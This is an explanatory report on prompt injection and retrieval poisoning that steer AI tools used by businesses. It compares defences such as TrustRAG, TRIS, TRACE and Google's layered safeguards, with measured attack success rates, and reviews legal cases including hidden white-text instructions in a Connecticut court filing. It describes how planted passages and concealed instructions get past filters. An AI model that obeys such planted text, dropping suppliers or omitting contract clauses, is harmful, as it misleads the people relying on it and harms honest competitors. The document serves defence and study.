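A tool can reorder search results before the model reads them. Luo and Chen tried this as one of four defences in FORGE, putting editorial pages first, commercial pages second and user-generated content last, without changing the text of any page. Across six open-weights models, the fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1%. Every model improved and the method discarded no genuine recommendations, but about five in six fake recommendations remained.

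The design of the test may partly explain the small effect. Luo and Chen altered the top three pages whatever kind of site they were on. Given the share of user-generated content at each rank, only about a third of the altered pages were on such sites:

(52.4% + 25.3% + 23.6%) / 3 ≈ 34%

Reordering the list could not move the other two thirds to the bottom. Firm X would find it much harder to place its text on a news site than on a forum, so the defence might work better against real forum posts than it did in FORGE.

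However, the editorial group also includes brands' own websites, so this rule could move Firm X's own page above an honest forum thread that criticises the firm. A business that copies the idea should probably put suppliers' own sites in a separate group.

### Filtering passages that look planted

An attacker usually plants several passages about the same question in a document store, and these tend to resemble each other. TrustRAG, a filter for RAG systems, looks for unusually tight groups of similar passages and removes them. It can also remove passages that conflict with what the model learned in training.

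RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers, so a few false passages can't dominate. Bin Munir and colleagues tested both defences and their own filter, TRIS, against the PoisonedRAG attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of questions the model answered correctly during the attack.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
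|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
| TrustRAG | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| RobustRAG | 2% / 63% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 76% |
| TRIS | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |

RobustRAG had only 5% accuracy on HotpotQA because its settings were poorly chosen. In a smaller test with better settings, it answered 66.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and the attack succeeded in 3.3% of cases. Its main drawback is that it needs 31 to 36 model calls per question.

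TRIS has three layers:

1. A second embedding model converts the retrieved passages into vectors, and a program sorts them into three groups by similarity. TRIS keeps the largest group.
2. TRIS compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards any passage that largely repeats the question.
3. A language model answers the question without any passages, then reads each passage separately. TRIS drops a passage that strongly contradicts this answer, unless the passage gives evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, TRIS keeps the passage.

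The second layer provides most of the protection. On its own, it cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, because the attack puts the question at the start of each planted passage. The first two layers add only about 12 milliseconds per question.

An attacker can get around the second layer by rewording the question. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried this with the first two layers on, the attack succeeded in 32% of cases. Turning on the third layer cut the success rate to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. An employee might accept that delay when comparing contracts but not when looking up a phone number.

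The third layer would probably help less with company documents, because the model has no prior belief about a firm's approved suppliers. In a test of ten questions about events after the model's training, this layer made no judgement on any of them, so it deleted no genuine passages but also gave no protection. Its exception for genuine updates may also be a weakness, because ToxicRAG disguises its false answers as updates.

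TRIS also needs enough passages to sort into groups. The attack succeeded in 85% to 93% of cases when the system retrieved only five passages, but in 3% to 4% when it retrieved ten or more.

### When a filter deletes the evidence

TrustRAG's results look good partly because it was tested on questions about public facts that a model may already know. If the filter removes a useful passage, the model can still answer from memory. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events, which a model can answer only from the retrieved documents. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of those documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 29.13% to 5.79%.

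Jung and colleagues were promoting an attack designed to beat such filters, so they had a reason to look for TrustRAG's weak points. Even so, a company's knowledge base is more like NeoQA than Wikipedia. Documents about its travel policy or choice of supplier may well resemble each other, and a filter could mistake them for a coordinated attack. Before turning a filter on, a firm should test it on its own clean documents and count how many correct answers are lost.

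### Why an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms

A filter can also fail because poisoned pages are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about 8 web pages in a million. Imagine a filter that catches 99% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones. In a million pages, it would find

0.99 × 8 ≈ 8 poisoned pages

and raise

0.01 × 999,992 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

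Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct. If a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take more than 800 hours. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

rt / (rt + f(1 − r))

where r is the share of poisoned items, t is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on r:

| Filter and material | Share poisoned | Correct alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are correct |
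|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 99% filter on web pages | 0.0008% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| The 99% filter on CVs | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| TRACE on questions | 1% (invented) | 8,800 | 128,700 | 6.4% |

The same filter would therefore be far more useful to a recruiter than to someone monitoring the whole web. Pages in search results may contain planted text more often than randomly chosen pages, which would improve the result in the first row.

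The last row uses measured error rates for TRACE, a detector for company RAG systems that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. TRACE calculates which words in the retrieved passages influence the model's answer most. If the same influential words appear in several passages, it checks them again and then raises an alarm.

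With balanced settings, TRACE caught about 88% of poisoned questions and wrongly flagged about 13% of clean ones. When several honest passages agreed on the answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%, although this part of the test had only 17 questions. TRACE can't reliably distinguish agreement between honest sources, which a careful buyer hopes to find, from coordinated lies. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a firm can't normally run it on a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

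False alarms matter less if nobody has to review them. A web search tool could silently skip 1% of clean pages and usually find other pages with the same information. This would still hurt the owners of the skipped pages. A small supplier could disappear from shortlists without learning why and have no way to appeal.

### Training the model to ignore instructions

Developers have made clear progress in training models to resist planted instructions that pass the filters. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which keeps writing new planted instructions while the model learns to resist them and finish the user's task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks in its internal test of instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

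OpenAI and Anthropic also report results from tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. An attacker succeeds in these tests if at least one of 15 attempts works. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, published by Anthropic | Success within 15 attempts, published by OpenAI |
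|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |

The columns aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, so the two companies must have tested it under different conditions. The table shows that Opus 5 and Astra each improved on its own company's earlier models, but not how much safer Opus 5 is than Astra.

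The ranking of models also depends on the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost level in Gray Swan's test, but in another test, without added safeguards, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 did best in this test, at 0.93%, but came last of the four Claude models in Gray Swan's. These figures are for models that reasoned before they answered. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with this reasoning than without it (31.5% versus 17.8%), but reasoning made almost no difference for Opus 5.

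Repeated attacks can defeat even a well-trained model, and somebody who controls a web page can keep editing it until an attack works, as the attacker in SIREN did. VentureBeat reports that in one test of the older Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by that point. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

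The attacks in Gray Swan's test for OpenAI tried to make an AI agent steal data, destroy files or move money. The test didn't cover false claims, or whether a line on a supplier's website could change a shortlist. Such a line may look harmless enough for a model to obey.

Training can also make a model too suspicious, which may be why the instruction backfired in Paeng's earbud test. Developers therefore need to measure both how many honest brands a model rejects and how many attacks it resists.

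### Marking text as data, and Google's layers

Developers can add reminders and labels at little cost, without retraining the model. Microsoft's Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text as data. But work by Ye and colleagues suggests that a model can overlook a label when the text sounds like the user. Marking text as data also gives the model no reason to doubt a false claim, which is already data rather than an instruction.

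Google combines several measures of this kind. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers that it added around its Gemini model:

1. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Gemini can then leave out the affected files or refuse to answer.
2. Reminders placed around the content tell Gemini to do the user's task and ignore any orders in the text.
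3. Gemini doesn't display images from outside web addresses, which an attacker could use to send data out, and it removes suspicious links.
4. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
5. A notice tells the user when a defence has blocked something.

Only the first two layers could stop a planted instruction from changing a recommendation. The third and fourth mainly protect data and prevent harmful actions. The notice might help a buyer by warning that a supplier's brochure contained hidden instructions, which is a good reason to distrust the supplier.

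Google has to keep updating these layers. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that staff and outside researchers add each new attack to a catalogue. Google then generates variations of the attack, retrains its classifiers and compares how attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs perform with and without the new defence.

Gavish says that training has reduced successful attacks on Gemini but gives no rate, so a buyer can't use this evidence to compare Gemini with Claude or GPT. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of up to 92% for a group of rivals that includes Gemini 3 Pro, but that model is now old.

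Safeguards around a model can matter as much as its training. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in its Chrome browser extension against an attacker that combined many known methods. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the newer Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. That result comes from Anthropic's own system card, and 129 scenarios can't cover everything an attacker might try.

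A stricter approach takes some decisions away from the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system based on information flow control. In such a system, ordinary software tracks which data came from outsiders and applies fixed rules about what that data may influence. A rule could stop a web page from triggering a payment, however persuasive its text was. But a rule couldn't stop outside pages from influencing a buyer's shortlist, because the buyer wants the answer to draw on them.

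### When telling the model to be sceptical backfires

Telling an AI tool to be careful about fake reviews can make it easier to fool. Luo and Chen tested an instruction to treat unfamiliar brands with caution and give more weight to claims that several sources support. On the six closed models, the average fooled rate rose by 24 percentage points, from about 33% to 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest rise, at 44 points. On the six open-weights models, the average rate fell by about 3 points.

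The instruction did the most harm in markets where the models were fairly safe without it. The fooled rate rose by 32 points for smartphones but only 6 for restaurants, and it fell clearly only for skincare, by 11 points. Luo and Chen think the instruction makes a model examine an unfamiliar brand it would otherwise have ignored, which gives the false pages more influence.

The instruction's wording may also have contributed. It advised looking for agreement, and a model that did so would have found it, because the top three pages all promoted the fake. An instruction to check whether sources are independent might work better, but FORGE did not test one.

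FORGE counts any mention of the fake brand, so some of the rise could also come from answers that warn against it. The main test produced hardly any warnings, but a sceptical prompt could produce more. A firm that writes its own cautionary prompt should read the answers rather than rely on a search for brand names.

### Checking the answer before the user sees it

The last two defences in FORGE remove doubtful brands from the finished answer. The prior filter keeps a brand only if the same model could have recommended it without reading any pages. The agreement filter keeps a brand only if it appears on at least four of the ten pages.

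| Filter | Fakes removed | Genuine recommendations removed, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior filter (six models) | 95% | 68% | 62–79% |
| Agreement filter (twelve models) | 90% | 63% | 52–73% |

If a buyer asked for five suppliers and received five genuine ones, either filter would remove about three of them. The prior filter is especially likely to remove new firms, because a model can't recall a supplier that opened after its training. It would leave the buyer with roughly the answer the model could have given without searching.

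The agreement filter's 90% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Luo and Chen altered three pages and the filter required four, so the fake normally fell one page short. An attacker who knew the rule could publish a fourth page. A higher threshold would make the attack harder but would remove even more of the honest firms that few sites have reviewed.

These filters could still be useful for labelling brands instead of deleting them. The tool could show that only one page mentions a brand, and the buyer could check that supplier first. This would keep the genuine recommendations, but it would help only buyers who act on the label.

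### Controls inside a company

A company can control who edits its knowledge base, unlike the open web. Restricting edit rights works equally well against malicious instructions and false claims, because it keeps out the document that contains them. A firm could store approved policies and supplier lists in a folder that only a few people can change, and keep brochures, emails and support tickets elsewhere. The AI tool would then answer questions about company policy only from the approved folder.

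Tight edit rights would stop Firm X's brochure from passing as a company document, but they wouldn't stop someone like Eve in the ConfusedPilot test if writing sales reports was part of her job. They also slow down corrections. If only two people can change the travel policy and both are on leave, the tool keeps quoting the old allowance.

Provenance helps with documents that many people need to edit. The company labels each passage with who wrote it, who changed it, when, and whether it came from outside. The tool can then exclude expired documents or show the buyer that a claim about Firm X came from Firm X.

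The record of a document's origin should come from the company's login and email systems. Schuster and colleagues found that an official-sounding name was enough to make a model treat a source as reliable, so a source named in the text proves little about who wrote it. When an employee pastes an AI answer into a new report, the company also needs to keep the links to the documents behind that answer.

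For outside research, a firm can restrict its tool to an approved list of websites, but a stricter list excludes more pages. In FORGE's search results, 20.6% of pages were editorial, so a tool limited to editorial sites would lose about four pages in five. That list would also exclude forums, where some of the most candid complaints about suppliers appear. Someone has to review the list regularly, because approved sites can publish paid articles or change owners.

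Human checks are the most flexible defence, since a person can phone the organisation that supposedly gave Firm X its award. They are also slow, so a firm has to choose which answers to check. Suppose a check takes half an hour and costs £20 in staff time. If a bad contract would waste £5,000, checks pay for themselves if at least one in 250 prevents a bad choice. For a £50 purchase, two in five would have to. Firms could therefore reasonably require checks for new suppliers and large contracts, but not for small purchases.

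### Whether citations protect the reader

AI companies often present links to sources as a safeguard, because a doubtful user can open them. For a citation to expose planted text, three things have to happen:

P(reader catches it) = P(opens the link) × P(page shows the problem) × P(reader recognises it)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened, as in the earlier formula for a live search. How well citations protect readers therefore depends on more than how often people open links, because a citation can fail to protect even a reader who opens every link.

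The second probability is close to zero for hidden instructions. Citations don't show what the tool left out. If a planted instruction removes supplier B from the shortlist, nothing in the answer prompts the buyer to look for supplier B. An instruction can also remove the citation link, as in the ConfusedPilot test.

Readers can see false claims on the page, but they still have to recognise them as false. Human experts in the study by Wan and colleagues judged 89.5% of the invented evidence credible. If half of buyers opened the link and judged as well as the experts, buyers would catch the lie about 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.105). This estimate is rough, because the half is assumed and the experts were judging news claims instead of product reviews. But even if every buyer opened the link, they would catch the lie only about 10% of the time.

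Citations are more useful against claims that the model made up, such as the community praise in FORGE, because a buyer who opens the cited pages won't find those claims there. Links also help readers compare sources that disagree. Citations are more valuable if the firm saves a copy of each cited page, including the text its extractor produced, because Firm X could remove its hidden note before anybody investigates.

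## What a business stands to lose and who is liable

If a buyer doesn't notice that Firm X's award is invented and signs with the firm, the buyer's company pays for a worse invoicing service. Supplier B loses a sale and may never learn why. Firm X gains a customer and takes on a legal risk. A business can be in any of these three positions, sometimes more than one at once.

A company that relies on a steered AI answer loses money through its own decision, such as signing a bad contract or hiring a weak candidate. It can reduce this risk by checking more of the AI's answers.

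A company that AI tools misdescribe or leave out has less control, because the damage happens in other people's conversations with those tools. Employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, told the company that Google's AI Overviews contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025). Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. It blames Google, not a rival, but a planted claim could do the same harm. Small firms may be the most exposed. Landymore reports that smaller brands were the most likely to lose their place to scam sites in Podqi's shopping study.

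A company may not know that its own marketing is poisoning AI answers. Microsoft found website plugins that add memory requests to "Summarize with AI" buttons, so a web designer could install one without telling management. The New York State Bar Association's *The Lanham Act and the Potential for Liability When Businesses Advertise Online* warns that a business can be liable for false advertising without knowing it, including when it hires an outside marketing service.

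### Four questions for judging exposure

A firm can judge the risk of each use of an AI tool by asking who can write the text the tool can read, how likely the tool is to retrieve that text, whether anyone checks the answer, and what decision follows from it.

| Use | Who can write the text | Chance that the tool reads it | Decision that follows | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier shortlist | Anyone who publishes online, and suppliers who send brochures | Low on crowded subjects, high on obscure ones | Which supplier gets the contract | The buyer looks into the firms on the list |
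| CV screening | Each applicant | Certain | Who gets an interview | A recruiter reads the top few |
| Customer-service bot | Staff, and customers if it reads tickets or reviews | High for unusual questions | A customer buys, cancels or asks for a refund | Nobody, until a customer complains |
| Summary of the other side's contract | The other side | Certain | Whether to sign | A lawyer, if one reads the original |

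A buyer won't discover that supplier B is missing by investigating the firms on a shortlist. It would help more to start with a few names from a trade association or a colleague and ask why the tool left any of them out.

Interviews will expose many of the weak candidates who get through CV screening, but no later step brings back the good candidates they displaced. Recruiters could therefore learn more by reading a random sample of rejected CVs than by rereading the top ones.

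A company's risk from its customer-service bot depends mostly on who can write the text the bot reads. If the bot reads old support tickets, a customer could state a false refund rule in one, and the bot might repeat it to someone else. That person has no reason to doubt the company's own bot, and the company may have to pay.

Contracts are probably the worst case, because the other side writes every word and signing can bind the firm for years. One could contain a hidden instruction to leave the automatic renewal clause out of the summary. The simple remedy is for someone to read the original before signing and use the summary only as a guide, after checking that the text the tool received matches the visible page.

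### An expected loss, with invented figures

A firm can turn the four questions into a rough yearly cost:

expected loss = n × r × c × m × L

Here n is the number of decisions a year, r is the chance that poisoned text reaches the model, c is the chance that it changes the decision, m is the chance that nobody notices in time, and L is the loss from one bad decision. Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened.

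The figures in this example are all invented. A firm uses an AI tool to choose 40 suppliers a year. Poisoned text reaches the model in 5% of cases, changes the choice in 30% of those, and goes unnoticed 80% of the time. A bad choice costs £5,000.

40 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.80 × £5,000 = £2,400 a year

At £20 a check, as in the earlier example, checking every choice costs £800 a year. If the checks catch half of the bad choices that would otherwise be missed, they save £1,200, which is more than they cost. But if poisoned text reaches the model in only 1% of cases, they save just £240. The checks break even when the rate is about 3.3%. No study has measured this rate for supplier searches, so a firm should try several values of r before it trusts the result.

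The losses are also more uneven than the average suggests. With the original figures, the chance of a costly mistake is 1.2% per decision, so the firm would lose nothing in about 62% of years (0.988⁴⁰). A single contract with £500,000 at stake would have an expected loss of £6,000, more than all 40 ordinary choices together, so it would justify days of checking.

### Hidden text in a Connecticut court filing

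On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit over access to health care records, filed a motion with the Connecticut Superior Court. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), the motion contained instructions to AI models in tiny white letters, below the heading and again at the end. Any model reading the motion was to agree with it and treat an earlier ruling against Elliott as an error to correct. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instructions.

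Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper. On 31 July he warned Elliott about concealed text and ordered him to explain himself at a hearing on 4 August. Elliott hid more messages after the warning, including some on the morning of the hearing. He told the judge that the later messages were a joke and that he had been auditing the court's AI systems, but the judge did not believe the audit claim.

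*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August. Judge Spader compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side cannot see or answer. He wrote that Elliott could have addressed AI tools in plain, visible words, and that hiding the instruction was evidence of its malicious purpose. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text did not affect any ruling, but the judge held that the attempt was wrong in itself.

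The judge took away Elliott's right to file electronically, calling this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. Elliott must now bring his documents to the clerk's office on paper, and his case continues.

Connecticut's new court rule on AI covers unreliable output, such as invented cases, but was not written with input tampering in mind. Judge Spader therefore relied on the court's general authority over its proceedings and on the duty to be honest with the court. He found no American precedent but cited a Brazilian labour court that had punished lawyers in May 2026 for hiding white text to manipulate the court's AI docketing tool, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*.

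The decision has limited force outside a courtroom because a judge's special powers over people who file documents with the court don't extend to a supplier's brochure. The reasoning about concealment could still apply, however. Firm X would struggle to give an innocent explanation for using white text to ask AI tools to rank it first.

Judge Spader used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian decision. A business that thinks it keeps outside documents away from AI may still be exposing them to AI through its translation and drafting software.

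### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can be responsible for what its AI tool tells customers even if it never approved the answer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

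In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

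The link to the correct page did not help the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Citations may therefore not protect other firms from liability for their bots' mistakes.

The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today points out, was not a court decision. Nobody had poisoned the chatbot. The tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, so if an outsider's text caused a false promise, a company that had restricted its bot's sources and tested its answers could argue that it had been careful. A company that let the bot read unreviewed customer posts would have a weaker case.

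### Deception and false advertising in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Firm X's invented award fits this definition well. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake customer reviews. The white-letter note is harder to classify because no consumer reads it. The FTC would probably have to argue that the note misleads consumers through the AI tool's answer.

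The FTC has so far pursued a different kind of deception. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) counts 13 FTC actions over "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI products can do. The agency has also become more reluctant to penalise the makers of AI tools. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews. Holland & Knight (2026) infer from this that the FTC won't broadly restrict a tool merely because people could misuse it.

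In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their own products' answers. The statement distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by technical limits, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. It would therefore clearly cover a provider that secretly sold places on a shortlist, but probably not one that Firm X had fooled.

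Supplier B would not have to wait for the FTC, because the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a business sue a competitor whose false advertising has harmed it. Bona Law describes a case in which a court held a seller liable after its employees upvoted its good Amazon reviews and downvoted the bad ones. Diverting a competitor's customers can also support a claim. *Landing page that misdirected searchers away from real senior living community* (Tushnet, 2025) describes a referral company whose page about a care home sent enquiries to other homes in its network. The court refused to dismiss the care home operator's lawsuit.

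The closest case about content aimed at machines involves two car transport firms. Montway accuses its rival Nexus of sabotaging it by creating more than 2,350 spam links to Montway's website. On 2 June 2026, Judge Matthew Kennelly allowed the false advertising claim to proceed and compared the links to negative advertisements. Relevant Audience's *US Judge Lets Toxic Backlink Sabotage Claim Proceed as False Advertising* stresses that Kennelly has not found that Nexus created the links. He decided only that the law would recognise the claim if the allegations were true.

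Tushnet (2026), in *Court allows TM and false advertising claims*, doubts the judge's reasoning. The judge cited Montway's spending on online marketing, but Tushnet says this shows that Montway advertises, not that Nexus does. If other courts accept the judge's view, supplier B could argue that text written only for AI tools also counts as advertising. It would still have to link the text to lost sales, which is difficult when few buyers save the answers they receive.

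### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's rules depend on who the buyer is. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers and lists practices that are always unfair, including submitting false consumer reviews, posing as a consumer, and claiming an endorsement the trader never received. Firm X's forum review might break all three rules if it reached consumers.

A buyer who chooses invoicing software for a company isn't a consumer, so the Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive applies instead of the consumer directive. It covers advertising that deceives the people it reaches and is likely to affect their economic behaviour or harm a competitor. It defines advertising as a representation "in any form" that promotes goods or services. That seems broad enough to include a page written for AI tools, although the directive does not mention them. Unlike the consumer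 directive, it has no list of banned practices, so supplier B would have to show why the page is misleading. National authorities and courts enforce the directive, but none appears to have applied it to text planted for an AI tool.

China has gone further. Its Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false or misleading promotion, including claims about user reviews and a firm's honours. It also bans helping another business do this, so a GEO provider can be liable as well as its client. The 50,000-yuan fine on the provider in Shenzhen is the most direct penalty for content poisoning so far.

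A court in Hangzhou has also ordered two companies whose AI tool produced fake endorsements to pay 100,000 yuan to the social media platform where the posts appeared (Jiang, 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*). EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports that the court treated the platform's authentic content as a competitive interest that the law protects, and found that the companies had not taken reasonable care in how they ran the tool or in the purpose it served. Both reports date from May 2026, but China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) covered what seems to be the same judgment in August 2025.

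This is nearly the opposite of the FTC's decision on Rytr, which also sold a tool that could write fake reviews. But Rytr was a general writing tool, while the service in the Hangzhou case was aimed at one platform. The Hangzhou judgment may also let forums and review sites sue over fake posts directly, without waiting for a misled shopper or a displaced rival to sue.

### Who should pay

The strongest claim is against the author of the text. Firm X chose to deceive, profits from it and could stop without spending anything. False advertising laws already cover much of what it does. The hard part is finding the author and proving what effect the text had. Elliott had to put his name on his court filings, but an anonymous forum account may be impossible to trace, or may belong to a marketing agency abroad with no money.

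The AI provider is easier to find and can usually pay. It chooses the search system and trains the model, so one improvement can protect millions of users. On 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct AI agents should be liable for the harm the agents do, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He argued that an agent is only a tool that carries out someone's instructions. But an outsider writes a planted instruction, so under the same argument liability could fall back on Firm X.

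The International Center for Law & Economics opposes extending deception law to cover AI providers. In comments to the FTC, it argues that liability ordinarily requires a statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that the major providers may not have made one. It also argues that market forces punish companies whose systems keep giving unreliable answers. The market argument is weak for content poisoning, because buyers who can't tell that a company steered an answer have no reason to switch to another tool.

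In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against a provider whose chatbot had given the wrong address for a university campus and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. According to Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault, so a false answer alone does not make it liable. Air Canada's case was also decided under a fault-based test, but the airline had misinformed its own customer about its own refund policy, and it lost.

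American courts are still deciding claims against AI providers. In *Advance Local v. Cohere*, a court refused to dismiss a claim that an AI company had attributed invented articles to real publishers, according to Mondaq's *Cited and Indicted*. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* describes a similar lawsuit by Encyclopaedia Britannica against OpenAI. In both cases, the publishers say the models made up the falsehoods. But if a model repeats Firm X's lie, the provider can reply that somebody else wrote it. Section 230, a US law, protects online services from many claims over content that others supply, but it is unclear whether it covers an AI answer assembled from other people's pages.

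The third candidate for liability is the company that uses the tool. It decides what the tool is for, often controls its sources, and knows which mistakes would cost enough to justify checking. Moffatt's case supports making the company pay when its bot misleads a customer, who can do none of these things. The company can object that it can't see inside the model or fix the provider's search system.

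American negligence law has a rough test for such disputes, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. This is usually written as

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. In the invented example, a £20 check prevents an average loss of £30 (half of 0.012 × £5,000), so skipping it looks careless. If only 1% of searches are poisoned, the check prevents a loss of £6, and skipping it looks reasonable. The test can give different answers for different defences. A provider can train a model to ignore hidden instructions far more cheaply than each customer can inspect every page, while a company can check its own approved supplier list more cheaply than the provider can.

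No court appears to have awarded money to a buyer who chose a supplier because of planted text, or to a business that lost its place in an AI answer because of it. Courts also don't seem to have decided whether a company is liable when an outsider's text makes its bot mislead a customer. Until they do, a contract offers more certainty. A buyer can require suppliers to guarantee that their quotes and brochures contain no concealed text. If Firm X then hides a note in its brochure, the buyer can bring an ordinary claim for breach of contract without needing a new legal theory about AI.
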